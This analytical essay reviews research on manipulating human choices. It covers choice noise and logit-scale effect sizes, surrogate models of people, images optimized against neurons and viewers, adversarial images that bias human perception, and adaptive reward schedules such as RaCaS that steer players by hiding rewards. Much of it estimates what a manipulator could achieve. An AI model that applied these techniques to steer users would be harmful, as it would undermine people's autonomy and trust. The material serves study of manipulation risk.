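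Finally, some apparent noise has causes that the experimenter failed to record, such as a bad night's sleep or the previous question. *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction* models how people predict the next item in a sequence. They predict as if they kept a fading count of recent patterns, so an experimenter who had not recorded the sequence would mistake its influence for randomness. The drift towards safer gambles is another such cause. Sanborn and colleagues add that successive errors are correlated over long stretches, so a person's recent answers help somewhat in predicting the next one.

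### What an attacker with perfect knowledge couldn't predict

An attacker might know everything about a person's preferences, habits and history up to the moment of choice, yet be unable to foresee random fluctuations in the person's brain. No causes would go unrecorded, but sensory noise and imprecise reasoning would still limit the attacker's predictions, because they arise while the person is taking in the message and deciding. Deliberate randomization would also limit them if the person mixed answers unpredictably, though someone who hedges by alternating between two answers is easy to predict.

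How much of a person's inconsistency is noise to an attacker depends on what the attacker can measure. *Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning* found that how consistently people respond to identical images depends on the phase of a brain rhythm at the time. With a live recording of that rhythm, an attacker could account for some of the variation that would otherwise be noise.

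### Whether noise sets a ceiling

If people reverse themselves 25% of the time, no one can predict their answers to unchanged questions with more than about 75% or 85% accuracy. This limit doesn't apply to manipulation, because a manipulator changes the question.

In the logistic model, a manipulation that makes the target option more attractive adds a fixed amount to the logit. The probability that results depends on where the person started:

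| Size of push | Starting from 50% | Starting from 5% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 logit | 73% | 12.5% | 2.7% |
| 3 logits | 95% | 51% | 17% |
| 4.6 logits | 99% | 84% | 50% |

A large enough push makes a choice nearly certain even if the noise stays the same, because only the size of the push relative to the noise matters. A push of 4.6 logits raises an indifferent person's chance of choosing the favored option from 50% to 99%. Doubling the temperature halves the push to 2.3 logits, which raises that chance to only 91%.

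Real people show the same thing in gambles where one option is better in every respect. A reversal rate of 2.39% means that they gave their favoured answer about 98.8% of the time. By the same calculation, the 25% reversal rate for closely matched gambles means that they gave it at most 85% of the time.

Lapses are an exception. If someone presses the wrong button 1% of the time whatever the options are, no push can make them choose the intended option more than 99% of the time. The reversal rates for the clearly better gambles suggest that lapses affected at most 1% to 3% of choices, which would put the ceiling at 97% to 99% or higher.

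A manipulation is therefore unreliable when its push is small compared with the noise and the person's resistance. On this scale, the original average for nudges, d = 0.43, is a push of about 0.8 logits, and the wording of the disease problem produces a push of about 2.2 logits. The card force in Vancouver raised the chance of a person naming the card from 1 in 52 to 98%, a push of nearly 8 logits. That would be enough to raise someone's chance of choosing an option from 5% to 99%. These are group figures, and they may understate the push on individuals because people start from different points. But there is no reason to expect a few words to produce a push of 8 logits on a choice that people care about.

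Small effects could also add up, as they do in an attack on a classifier. A change in wording that moves an indifferent person from 50% to 55% adds 0.2 logits, and 23 such changes would add 4.6 if they acted independently, but the manipulator would first have to find them.

### The cost of learning from noisy answers

Randomness in a person's decisions makes it harder to find messages that work, more than it hinders using them once found. An attacker who changes a picture sees at once whether the classifier's score has moved. After changing a message, a manipulator sees only a yes or a no, and the person might have given the same answer without the change.

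Suppose the manipulator wants to tell a message that works 55% of the time from one that works 50% of the time. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The number of trials needed for each message is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.55 and p₂ = 0.50, this comes to about 1,560 trials of each message, or 3,120 answers from one person, which would take five months at 20 questions a day. Larger improvements are much easier to detect. If the better message works 73% of the time, only about 66 trials of each message are needed. Small improvements are even harder to detect if the person is firmly opposed. For someone who starts at 5%, a push of 0.2 logits raises the rate only to 6%, and detecting that takes about 7,500 trials of each message.

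A manipulator who only wants to use the better of two messages doesn't need statistical proof. Picking whichever did better in 100 trials of each would be right about three times in four. Testing many changes together also reduces the number of trials needed. If every message includes a random half of the 23 changes, each answer provides evidence about all of them, and not many more than 3,120 answers would be enough to test the whole set, as long as the changes don't interfere with one another.

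Even so, this requires the person to stay the same over thousands of trials, as a randomized classifier does, but people remember earlier messages and get bored.

Response times can make each answer more informative. People decide more slowly when the options are closer in value, which Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe as well established, so if someone still refuses but hesitates longer, the message may have moved them. In the drift-diffusion model, a push of 1 logit on someone with a 1% chance of accepting raises that chance only to 2.7%, but it lengthens the average decision by 23%. Detecting the push would take about 1,000 trials of each message using yes-or-no answers, but about 160 using decision times. The lower figure assumes that the timings measure only the decision. In practice they also include reading and pressing a button, and people speed up during a session, so the saving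 would be smaller.

Physiological signals could also help by showing a reaction that never leads to a choice. Some searches for effective images already use recordings of neurons as feedback. Such recordings could in principle reduce the number of trials needed by more than response times do, if they measured the person's leaning before most of the noise entered the decision.

A manipulator can get information most easily from other people. A company can show each of two messages to 1,560 customers and learn in an afternoon which works better on average. How well that result applies to one target depends on how closely the target resembles those customers. It would still be a far better starting point than guessing, and the manipulator could then use the target's own answers only for the final adjustments.

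### How well models predict human choices

A manipulator could use a model trained on many people's choices as a surrogate for the target. Centaur, published in 2025, is a 70-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen smaller models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on the same data.

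Model size made little difference when the models predicted the choices of new people in experiments that were in the training data. The eight models that Oh and Gobet mainly compare assigned an average probability of 58% to 60% to the choice a person actually made (a geometric mean, calculated from the models' average loss). Their reproduction of Centaur was in the same range. Before the extra training, the figure for the smallest of the eight was 48%. Each doubling of the training data also helped less than the one before.

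Oh and Gobet suggest that such models can be used to estimate the noise ceiling, the best prediction that the randomness of people's answers allows. The bunching looks like a ceiling, but noise may not be the cause. As Oh and Gobet acknowledge, the training method may be missing structure that another method could find. No participant in the collection appears in more than one experiment, so the models also can't show how much someone's behaviour in one task would reveal about their behaviour in another.

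Repeated questions are a stricter test because they measure the noise directly. *Modeling second-order boundary perception* fitted a separate model to each of five people, using each person's judgments of 3,000 visual patterns. Each person then judged another 1,000 patterns twice. The models agreed with the person almost as often as the person agreed with themselves, with median gaps of about one to five percentage points. The best possible model might do slightly better, since a model can agree with a person more often than the person agrees with themselves. For a narrow task, then, about 3,000 answers can be enough to build a surrogate of one person that comes close to the noise limit.

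Models predict people's choices much less accurately on kinds of tasks that were not in their training data. On eighteen such experiments, Oh and Gobet's eight models gave people's actual choices an average probability of only 36% to 45%. The larger models were clearly better here, and the improvement with size showed no sign of levelling off, so bigger models or more varied data would probably give better predictions. For now, a surrogate is most accurate on questions like those people have already answered, but a search for the most effective message would tend to lead away from such questions.

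## Experiments that optimize images against neurons and viewers

Experimenters have searched for images that control a neuron, a brain region or a viewer's answer. Their methods draw on three ingredients that are easy to confuse. The first is a surrogate model, which the experimenter uses to search with gradients on a computer before showing the target anything. The second is live feedback, or closed-loop search, in which the target's responses determine which images come next. The third is fitting to one individual, which makes the images suit that brain rather than brains in general. An experiment can have any of the three without the others. For example, a surrogate can imitate people on average, and even if it is fitted to one person, the experimenter may not adjust the images after seeing that person's reaction.

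### Controlling a neuron through a model

In 2019, the neuroscientists Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo used a surrogate to control neurons in monkeys' area V4, a middle stage of the visual system. According to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*, they worked in four steps.

1. Show the same pictures to an animal and to an artificial network trained to recognize objects, and record the responses of 5 to 40 of the animal's neurons.
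2. Match each neuron with a part of the network that responds to the pictures in a similar way.
3. Use the matched network to generate a picture that should make a chosen neuron fire far more than natural pictures usually do.
4. Show that picture to the animal and see whether the neuron responds as predicted.

The optimized images made the neurons about 40% more active, on average, than natural pictures did. The researchers also tried the harder task of activating one neuron while keeping its neighbours quiet. For most of the neurons they tested, the neighbours' activity rose only a little.

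Neuroscientists call such experiments closed-loop, as *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* does, because the researchers return to the animal to check the model's predictions. By the definition used here, this one was open-loop. The researchers used the neurons' responses to ordinary pictures to build the surrogate, but the responses to the generated pictures didn't affect what the animals saw next.

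The surrogate predicted responses to natural pictures with nearly 90% accuracy, but its accuracy was only about 54% for the generated pictures, which mattered most. Ren and Bashivan (2024) studied this gap in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize*, using recordings from V4 in three monkeys. For natural pictures, a surrogate built on a common network predicted 85% of the neurons well, with a correlation above 0.6 between predicted and actual responses. For generated pictures, it predicted only 38% of them well, and for 40% the correlation was below 0.4. Fitting the surrogate to generated pictures instead improved its predictions for those but made it almost useless for natural ones.

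A search for extreme responses soon leaves the range for which the surrogate has data, as it does with surrogates of people's choices. But the 40% gain shows that a mediocre surrogate can be good enough, because the search can end at a picture that works even if the surrogate's predictions aren't accurate for every picture.

### Evolving pictures from a neuron's firing

In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) optimized images using live feedback from a neuron instead of a model of it. They used a generator, a network that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. Each search began with 40 random grey textures. A monkey kept its eyes on a fixed point while each picture appeared for a tenth of a second, and the experimenters counted how often the neuron fired. They kept the ten lists that produced the most firing, made 30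 new ones by mixing and randomly altering lists from that round, and showed the resulting 40 pictures. They repeated this for up to 250 rounds, which took one to three hours.

One neuron could therefore respond to as many as 10,000 pictures in an afternoon, and each response was a number rather than a yes or no. A person answering 20 questions a day would need more than a year to give that many answers. Keeping the ten best lists also gave some protection against luck, because a picture that scored well by chance would probably score worse in the next round and drop out.

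Firing rates changed significantly in 45 of 46 experiments, with an average rise of 25 to 84 spikes per second, depending on the animal. Ponce and colleagues also mixed in a fixed set of comparison pictures, and responses to these stayed level or fell slightly, so the neurons had not simply become more active. The evolved pictures produced significantly more firing than the best comparison pictures in 24 experiments and significantly less in one, with no clear difference in the other 21. One recording site responded slightly more to photographs of one of the animals' caretakers in a mask and gown than to any picture the search produced.

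This method is much the same as the gradient-free attacks on classifiers. Ponce and colleagues tried it on an artificial network first, where it often found pictures that activated a unit more than any of 1.4 million photographs did. Real neurons are harder to work with because their responses may drift during a session. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* compares two searches on one neuron by mixing their pictures at random, so that any drift affects both equally.

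Controlling neurons is thus nearly as reliable as attacking classifiers. But neither experiment tried to change an animal's behaviour, and Ponce and colleagues' monkeys only had to keep looking at a point. The firing of one neuron contributes very little to a decision.

### Brain regions in people

Researchers can seldom record single neurons in people, so they mostly rely on functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow in small cubes of brain called voxels, or on electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical activity through the scalp. Each measurement combines the activity of a huge number of neurons.

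Bashivan told MIT News that a good model of the neurons involved in emotion might one day help to treat mood disorders. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* studies the amygdala, a region involved in processing emotions. The researchers fitted a model that predicts the activity of each amygdala voxel from a picture's features, and used the fitted weights to score new pictures. They then evolved pictures to raise the score, much as Ponce and colleagues had done. Because the score came from the fitted model, the search shows what drives the model, not necessarily the amygdala itself.

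In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) fitted models to individuals, using data from eight people who had each looked at thousands of photographs in a scanner. For each person and brain region, they started a separate search from each of the same 1,000 photographs. A second model of the same person, not used in the search, then picked the 50 results with the highest predicted response. In all six regions they studied, the pictures made for one person resembled each other more than they resembled the pictures made for anyone else. In a region that responds to faces, for example, the pictures for two people emphasized young children, while those for a third mostly showed groups of adults.

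These individual differences come from a simulation that used one model of a person to make the pictures and another model to evaluate them. Chen and colleagues also scanned new participants as they viewed pictures aimed at the amygdala, and the measured activity was consistent with the predictions. Because the participants were new, this looks like evidence that such pictures transfer between people, not that fitting them to one person helps.

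*MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses EEG in a closed loop to search for a picture that produces a chosen pattern of brain activity. In each round, the program scores several pictures by how closely the brain responses to them match the target pattern, then favours pictures similar to those that scored best. It also fits a simple surrogate model to the scores so far and uses the model's gradient to guide an image generator.

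Li and colleagues consider live EEG too costly and impractical for large experiments, so they did much of their testing on proxy models that predict a person's EEG from a picture. The best proxy's predictions had an average correlation of 0.34 with real recordings. Because the recordings are noisy, even a perfect model's correlation would not be much higher, and the lower estimate of that limit is 0.39. Li and colleagues also ran two tasks with people. In one, EEG guided a search for a picture that matched what the participant had in mind. The other tried to influence emotions, using participants' own ratings of how they felt as feedback. A manipulator could get either kind of feedback only from a very cooperative victim.

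| Experiment | Surrogate model | Live feedback | Fitted to one individual | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated from a model of V4 neurons | Yes | No | Yes | Monkeys' neurons |
| Pictures evolved from firing | No | Yes | Yes, through the feedback | Monkeys' neurons |
| Personalized pictures for fMRI | Yes | No | Yes | Models of the same people, plus a scan of new people |
| EEG loop | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the feedback | Proxy models, plus two tasks with people |

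### Small changes that bias people's choices

Experiments on perception measure people's answers instead of their brain activity. The early ones tested whether image changes that fool neural networks also fool people. Researchers optimized the images against a surrogate model, without live feedback from viewers or fitting to individuals.

Elsayed and colleagues optimized their altered pictures against ten networks at once, each with an added filter that imitates the blurring of the human eye. They allowed each pixel to change by up to 32 levels on the scale from 0 to 255, which a viewer can notice. Their 38 participants saw each picture for only 63 to 71 milliseconds. People make some mistakes at that speed even with unaltered pictures, so a small effect is easier to detect. The brain also has little time for feedback between its visual areas, and these networks have no such feedback.

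Any visible noise might make people less accurate, so Elsayed and colleagues included two controls. In the first, they turned the change upside down before adding it to the picture, and most participants made fewer mistakes than they did with the original change. In the second, both available answers were wrong. For example, a participant might see an airplane, altered so that networks would classify it as a dog, and have to choose "cat" or "dog". Participants chose the targeted class more than half the time, so the changes influenced which answer they gave.

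In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) found that, with brief viewing, changes of the same size raised people's error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with upside-down changes. With unlimited viewing time, people still made mistakes on 13.5% of the altered cat and dog pictures and 8.9% of the controls, though Veerabadran and colleagues warn that the changes may simply have hidden important parts of some pictures.

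They then tried much smaller changes, again without a time limit. A participant saw two copies of one photograph, such as an omelette, each altered towards a different category, and was asked which looked more like a cat. Neither copy looked anything like a cat, and *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that people typically felt their choice was arbitrary. When pixel values changed by at most 2 levels, people chose the copy altered towards the named category 52% of the time. A network not used to make the pictures chose it 85.3% of the time. The bias in people grew with the size of the change, up to the maximum of 16 levels, but averaged only about 3 to 7 percentage points across the experiments.

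On the logit scale, a rise from 50% to 52% is an increase of 0.08, compared with about 1.8 for the network. The same increase would raise a 5% chance to 5.4%. Confirming the 52% rate in one person by the usual statistical standard would take about 4,900 choices. Veerabadran and colleagues point out that an effect can be weak in any individual and still reliable in a population. Among a million people as undecided as these participants, about 20,000 more would choose the favoured picture than by chance.

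The choice of surrogate also mattered. Veerabadran and colleagues compared pictures altered using a convolutional network, which applies small local filters, with pictures altered using a self-attention network, which can relate distant parts of a picture directly. When people had to say which of the two looked more like the target category, they chose the self-attention picture 60% to 63% of the time. Self-attention networks rely more on shape, as people do, and the changes made with them tended to follow the edges of objects. This suggests that changes transfer better to people when the surrogate processes pictures more like a person does.

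### How far people agree with ordinary networks

Zhou and Firestone argued that people can decipher adversarial images, and their headline results suggest very close agreement between people and networks. In one test, people picked the network's label from a pair. In another, they chose from 48 labels, and the study reported that 88% of people agreed with the network more often than chance.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that people chose the network's label for only about 10% of the pictures, compared with 2% by chance. The original analysis counted someone as agreeing more often than chance if they matched the network on just two of the 48 pictures. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45% of blindfolded people would have met that threshold. None of the 335 people in the two versions of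 the 48-label test matched the network on even half of the pictures.

They also ran a new test with harder alternatives. One picture contained a bright orange curve, and the network had labelled it a volcano with more than 99% confidence. People chose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can have an orange curve. For ten such pictures, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected by chance. When the alternatives were picked at random, they chose it 49.8% of the time.

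People were apparently using colours and rough shapes to rule out the unlikely answers. Zhou and Firestone had already tried a harder test, with the network's second choice as the alternative, and average agreement had fallen from 74% to 62%. I find Dujmović and colleagues' interpretation more convincing, because agreement almost disappeared once the rough features no longer helped. Ordinary networks share some of people's sensitivities, but not enough to be good surrogates.

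### Hardened guide models

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, got far larger effects by switching the surrogate to adversarially trained networks. They ran projected gradient descent, the standard attack, on these networks and showed 119 participants the resulting images for 200 milliseconds each. Participants then chose from nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab.

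Gaziv and colleagues limited the total size of the change instead of the change to each pixel value. They scaled pixel values to run from 0 to 1, squared every change, added up the squares and took the square root:

‖δ‖ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ₁₅₀₅₂₈²)

Two typical photographs are about 130 apart on this measure, and the maximum is 388. The main experiments limited changes to 30. Random changes of that size hardly affect people's ability to recognize a picture.

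With that budget, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original category. When the attack aimed at one of the eight other categories, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for a random guess. These figures are corrected for careless answers. In follow-up tests of the first kind, viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference. The targeted attack also worked 55% of the time on photographs from the internet and social media, and 70% of the time on pure noise.

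A change of 30 is equivalent to changing all 150,528 values by about 20 levels out of 255. That is below the 32-level limit in Elsayed and colleagues' experiment, and only a little above the largest changes in the experiments with pairs of pictures. Size alone therefore can't explain why the effect was so much larger. In control tests, changes of the same size built using an ordinary network had almost no effect on people, and blending in part of a real photograph from the target category, up to the same size limit, didn't work either.

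Adversarial training probably helps because it makes a network ignore small changes that mean nothing to people. An attack then has to alter shapes and textures that people also use in order to change the network's scores. The network is still an imperfect surrogate for a viewer, since changes had to be about twice as large to reduce people's accuracy by the same amount.

Hardening a network also doesn't guarantee that it will sort pictures as people do. Two hardened networks can disagree about the same picture, and at most one of them can agree with a person. Of the three levels of hardening that Gaziv and colleagues tried, the middle one had the strongest effect on people for a given budget. An attacker who wants to influence people therefore has to test a hardened surrogate on people before relying on it.

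The 60% is an average over pictures, target categories and viewers, so it could mean that six pictures in ten work on everyone or that every picture works on six people in ten. Gaziv and colleagues leave open which of these effects are common to all people and which are peculiar to individuals. If some pictures work on nearly everyone, an attacker can test pictures on a few volunteers, discard the failures and use the rest with confidence. Gaziv and colleagues made their pictures without any human feedback, so 60% is probably not the best this method can do.

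### Reliable changes and subtle changes

| Surrogate | Largest change | Viewing time | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | 2 levels per pixel value | Unlimited | 52% chose the favoured copy (chance: 50%) |
| Ordinary networks | 32 levels per pixel value | About 70 milliseconds | Errors rose by 4 to 9 points |
| Hardened network | 30 in total, equivalent to about 20 levels per pixel value | 200 milliseconds | 60% chose the target category (chance: 11%) |

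Nobody has yet found an image change that is invisible to people and also influences them reliably. A 2-level change is practically invisible, but it has almost no noticeable effect on any one person. The changes in the last row are much more reliable, but viewers can see features of the target category in the picture. This trade-off doesn't apply to attacks on ordinary classifiers, because a change too faint for a person to notice is enough to control the classifier's answer.

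Someone who calls Gaziv and colleagues' altered dog a bird isn't clearly mistaken. Elsayed and colleagues count an answer as wrong if it differs from the label people gave the original picture. That works for their own pictures, because people with unlimited time generally still saw the original category. They acknowledge that an experiment aimed at people with no time limit would need a different standard of truth. If everyone who studies a picture carefully says it shows a bird, no better-informed viewer is left to correct them.

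One could call it a mistake because the picture started as a photograph of a dog and most of that photograph is still there. The change is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs. On the other hand, what a picture shows depends on its content rather than its history. If a painter turned a picture of a dog into a bird with a few brushstrokes, the result would be a picture of a bird.

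Showing people the original and the altered version, with plenty of time to look, could settle particular cases. If they still saw a dog in the altered version, the brief glimpse had misled them. If they saw a bird, the attack was photo editing that used very small changes, which can mislead people about what was in front of the camera but doesn't reveal a fault in their vision. Viewing time had a small effect, so I lean towards photo editing for many of these pictures, although 800 milliseconds is still short.

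The distinction may not matter much to a manipulator, since an edited photograph that passes for a real one is useful either way. It matters more for whether a harmless-looking picture could secretly control what people think. The large effects are little evidence that one could, because they came from changes to what the picture shows. They resemble the card force, which is reliable because the magician controls what the spectator can see.

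### Pictures fitted to one viewer

*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treated viewers as individuals, unlike the perception experiments above. The researchers generated about 20,000 pictures of handwritten digits that were ambiguous between two numbers, such as a shape that might be a 3 or a 7. Volunteers each named the digit in 500 pictures. After excluding 154 people who had failed an attention check, the researchers had 116,715 answers from 246 people, about six per picture.

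Wei and colleagues trained networks in three stages. The basic network learned only from ordinary handwritten digits. The group network also learned from everyone's answers to the ambiguous pictures, and it predicted new answers about 20 percentage points more accurately. Each individual network was a copy of the group network trained further on one person's answers. This extra training added about another 5 points and improved accuracy for 241 of the 246 people, with the largest gain on the most ambiguous pictures. In a similar experiment with photographs of animals, training on the group's answers added about 4 points, and training on the individual's answers added about 2.

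So most of the improvement came from learning how people in general see these pictures. The group network can predict that a picture will divide viewers. For one type of network, the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement rose from 0.08 to 0.74 after group training. But the group network makes the same prediction for every viewer, so it can't predict which of two people will say 3 and which will say 7, and more data from other people can't change that.

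To test whether the individual networks could, Wei and colleagues brought 18 new people into the laboratory and arranged them in 18 overlapping pairs. Each person first named the digit in about 500 pictures, and the researchers fitted a separate network to each person's answers. For each pair, they then generated about 180 pictures that one person's network classified as one digit and the other person's network classified as another. Both people then named the digits in these pictures. The pictures were fixed before this second round, so only answers from the first round influenced them.

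A picture counted as a success if the two people gave different answers and both were intended digits, even if each person gave the digit meant for the other. The success rate was about 3 percentage points higher than for the first-round pictures. The share of successes in which each person gave the digit meant for them rose by about 12 percentage points. Both improvements were statistically significant.

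The 12 points are the better evidence that the pictures were fitted to individuals. Choice noise alone can easily make two people disagree about an ambiguous picture, but it is equally likely to split them either way, so it can't produce a preference for the intended direction. However, the first-round pictures came from networks that had not learned from anyone's answers, and Wei and colleagues didn't compare the personalized pictures with new ones made using the group network. Some of the 3-point rise in successes may therefore come from a better model of people in general.

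A rough calculation shows how small a push on each person could produce the 12 points. Suppose that both viewers are undecided between the two digits, and that each says the digit intended for them with probability q, independently of the other. The share of splits that go the right way round is then

q² / (q² + (1 − q)²)

The share is 50% at q = 0.5 and reaches 62% when q rises to only 0.56. The personalized pictures would then have moved each person by about 6 points, or 0.24 logits. This assumes that when the first-round pictures split people, they did so in the right direction half the time, as expected if the pictures weren't aimed at these particular viewers. Splits would become only slightly more common, rising from 50% to 50.7%, which fits the small rise in successes.

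Knowing the individual had a real effect, but it fell far short of control, even though the viewers had no reason to resist and the pictures were ambiguous from the start. The surrogates were also crude, since each learned from only about 500 of its person's answers. Similar people could supply some of the missing data. Wei and colleagues found eight clusters among the original 246 volunteers, and a network fitted to one person predicted others in the same cluster better than people outside it.

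Wei and colleagues also propose choosing pictures that would reveal the most about a particular viewer and using the answers to update that viewer's network. The process would then have live feedback as well as a surrogate fitted to the individual, and each answer would do more to improve the next picture.

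## Experiments that adapt rewards or advice to steer choices

Some experiments with small rewards have combined a surrogate model with live feedback, much as Wei and colleagues proposed for pictures. A program tracks one person's choices, uses the model to predict the next one, and sets the next reward based on that prediction.

### Practising on a simulated player

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built such a program for a simple game in which a player repeatedly picks one of two squares. A smiling face means the pick won a cent, and a sad face means it won nothing. Before each pick, the program, called the adversary, sets whether the left square, the right square, both or neither will pay. Its goal is to make the player pick one square, the target, as often as possible.

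The adversary has to place exactly 25 rewards on each square, because otherwise it could reward every choice of the target square and no choice of the other. But players see only the result of their own pick, so a reward on the square they didn't pick counts towards the 25 without their knowing about it.

Training the adversary on people would have taken far too many games, so Dezfouli and colleagues worked in three steps.

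1. Fit a surrogate. They took games that 484 people had played without an adversary and trained a recurrent network to predict each next choice. A recurrent network has a memory that it updates after every trial. It turned this memory into a probability for each square with the softmax rule.
2. Train the adversary. They froze the surrogate's weights and had a second network play against it many thousands of times. The second network scored a point whenever the surrogate picked the target, and gradually learned which placements of rewards scored best.
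3. Use it on new people. The surrogate no longer chooses anything. It takes in a real player's choices and rewards, and the adversary reads its memory to decide where to put the next reward.

In symbols, the adversary maximizes the expected value of

Σₜ 1(aₜ = target), subject to Σₜ rₜ(target) = Σₜ rₜ(other) = 25

where aₜ is the player's pick on trial t and rₜ is 1 for a square that pays on that trial and 0 for one that doesn't.

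This is a surrogate attack with live feedback, but it lacks the third ingredient, fitting to one individual. The surrogate has the same weights for every player, and only its memory varies with what the player has done so far.

The 157 people who played against the adversary picked the target 70% of the time on average, compared with 76.4% for the simulated player and the 50% expected from players with no preference. The adversary's effect on real people was therefore about three quarters of its effect on the simulated player. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the new players may have differed from the original 484. They also kept the surrogate very small, to limit the errors that surrogates make when a search goes beyond their data.

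In simulated games, the adversary rewarded the target square often at the start. Once the player had settled there, it used up the other square's rewards while the player was choosing the target, and rewarded the target only now and then to save rewards for later. If the player strayed, it rewarded the target more often for a while. Some simulated players tended to go back to the target right after trying the other square and winning nothing. The adversary put a reward on the other square just after each of these visits, when the player was about to go back to the target.

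### Errors and broken trust

Dezfouli and colleagues used the same method in two other games. In the go/no-go task, people pressed the space bar when they saw one shape and held back when they saw another. Pressing was correct in 90% of the 350 trials. The adversary could change only the order of the trials, and it was open-loop, meaning it received no information about how a player was doing.

The 139 people who got the adversary's order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for people who got a random order. The adversary put more of the "hold back" trials towards the end, when people make more errors, but spread them out, probably because a cluster would have kept people alert. About two extra errors in 350 trials is a small effect, although the adversary could change only the order of the trials.

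The third game is about trust. In each of ten rounds, an investor receives 20 units of money and can pass any of it to a trustee. The experimenter triples the amount passed, and the trustee decides how much to send back. People played the investor, and the adversary played the trustee. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one version of the adversary to earn as much as possible and another to make the two players' earnings equal.

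The greedy version repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and sent back nothing in the last round. Playing against 209 people, it earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. The fair version played against 155 people and left the two players' earnings significantly closer than either the greedy or the random trustee did. If an investor passed on 10 units, for instance, it repaid about a third of the resulting 30, which left both players with 20.

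The experiment's new result is that one training procedure found workable strategies for three quite different games. A shrewd human trustee could have worked out the greedy strategy without a computer, and the investors weren't irrational to trust someone who had so far repaid them.

### An adversary for the wrong learner

The adversary's success depended heavily on the surrogate being right. A common alternative model of human learning is Q-learning, in which a player keeps an estimate Q of what each option pays and moves it part of the way towards each new result:

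Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[r − Q(a)]

Here r is the reward for picking option a, and α sets how fast the estimate changes. The player usually picks the option with the higher estimate. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary against Q-learners and another against the surrogate fitted to people, then tested each adversary against the other's target.

Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, had run a similar test with Q-learners. They compared reward schedules built for Q-learning with schedules built for CATIE, a model in which people also follow trends, stick with their last choice and explore. Some schedules were fixed in advance and others adapted to the player.

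| Simulated player | Schedule | Built for this player | Built for a different one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learner (Dan and Loewenstein) | Fixed | 64% | 53% |
| Q-learner (Dan and Loewenstein) | Adaptive | 70% | 52% |
| Q-learner (Dezfouli and colleagues) | Adaptive | 73.4% | 55.2% |
| Surrogate fitted to people (Dezfouli and colleagues) | Adaptive | 76.4% | 58.1% |

The percentages are the share of picks that went to the target. A schedule built for the wrong player lost most of its effect, and adapting the schedule didn't restore that. Dan and Loewenstein got Q-learners to pick the target 55% of the time without modeling them, by putting the target's rewards first and the other square's rewards last.

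Attacks on image classifiers depend less on an accurate model of the specific network under attack, since changes built on several surrogate networks often work on a network that the attacker has never seen. In the reward game, the value of live feedback depends on how well the attacker interprets it. If a player switches away from the target option after a win, one model may predict a quick return and another a lasting change of mind, and the attacker would place rewards differently under each.

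### Fixed and adaptive schedules in competition

The game with two squares comes from the Choice Engineering Competition, which Dan and Loewenstein announced in 2019. Researchers submitted schedules for 100 picks, again with 25 rewards on each side. One track was for fixed schedules, of which about 6 × 10⁴⁶ are possible, and the other was for programs that set each reward based on the player's earlier choices. The organizers released the choices of 400 people who had each played one of 20 random schedules to help entrants tune their models, as *Model Calibration (prior to the competition)* describes.

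The organizers then tested the entries on 3,521 people recruited online, each assigned a single schedule. This test is the best available comparison of open-loop and closed-loop manipulation, because the game, the pay and the limit on rewards were the same for both.

An adaptive program called RaCaS, short for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick", had the largest effect. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) reports that 262 people picked the program's target 69.8% of the time. Two slightly different versions were entered and scored 70.4% and 69.2%, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance. The best fixed schedules reached about 64%. Both versions beat the leading fixed schedule significantly, with 95% confidence intervals for the advantage spanning roughly 2 to 8 percentage points.

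The fixed schedules shifted players' choices by about 0.58 logits and RaCaS by about 0.84, so live adaptation seems to have added roughly a quarter of a logit. That difference may not be due to adaptation alone, because RaCaS also relied on a different psychological idea from the fixed schedules.

### How the winning program worked

According to Springer Nature Communities' *Behind RaCaS*, the idea came about when two of its creators tried out fixed schedules on colleagues, who kept saying they had figured out the logic. The creators guessed that people enjoy a pattern they can predict, so they designed a program to offer such a pattern on the target side only.

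At first, the program rewards every second pick of the target. From the 12th trial it rewards every third pick, then every fourth and every fifth, before the gaps shorten again near the end. A player who keeps picking the target can discover the pattern, see it change, and discover the new one. If the player tries the other side, the pattern stops and resumes only when the player returns to the target. After ten picks in a row without a reward, the program switches to an easier pattern to draw the player back.

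RaCaS also has to assign 25 rewards to the other side. It places them on trials where the target also carries a reward, because a player following the pattern will almost certainly pick the target. It puts any remaining rewards on the last trials.

Hiding rewards creates a feedback loop. A player who favours the target sees most of its rewards and few of the other side's, so the other side looks worse than it is. The player then chooses it less often, which lets the program hide still more of its rewards. On average, about three quarters of the rewards that players collected came from the target. Someone who judged the two sides only by those rewards would have been right to prefer the target, so a player can reason soundly and still be steered by a program that controls the evidence.

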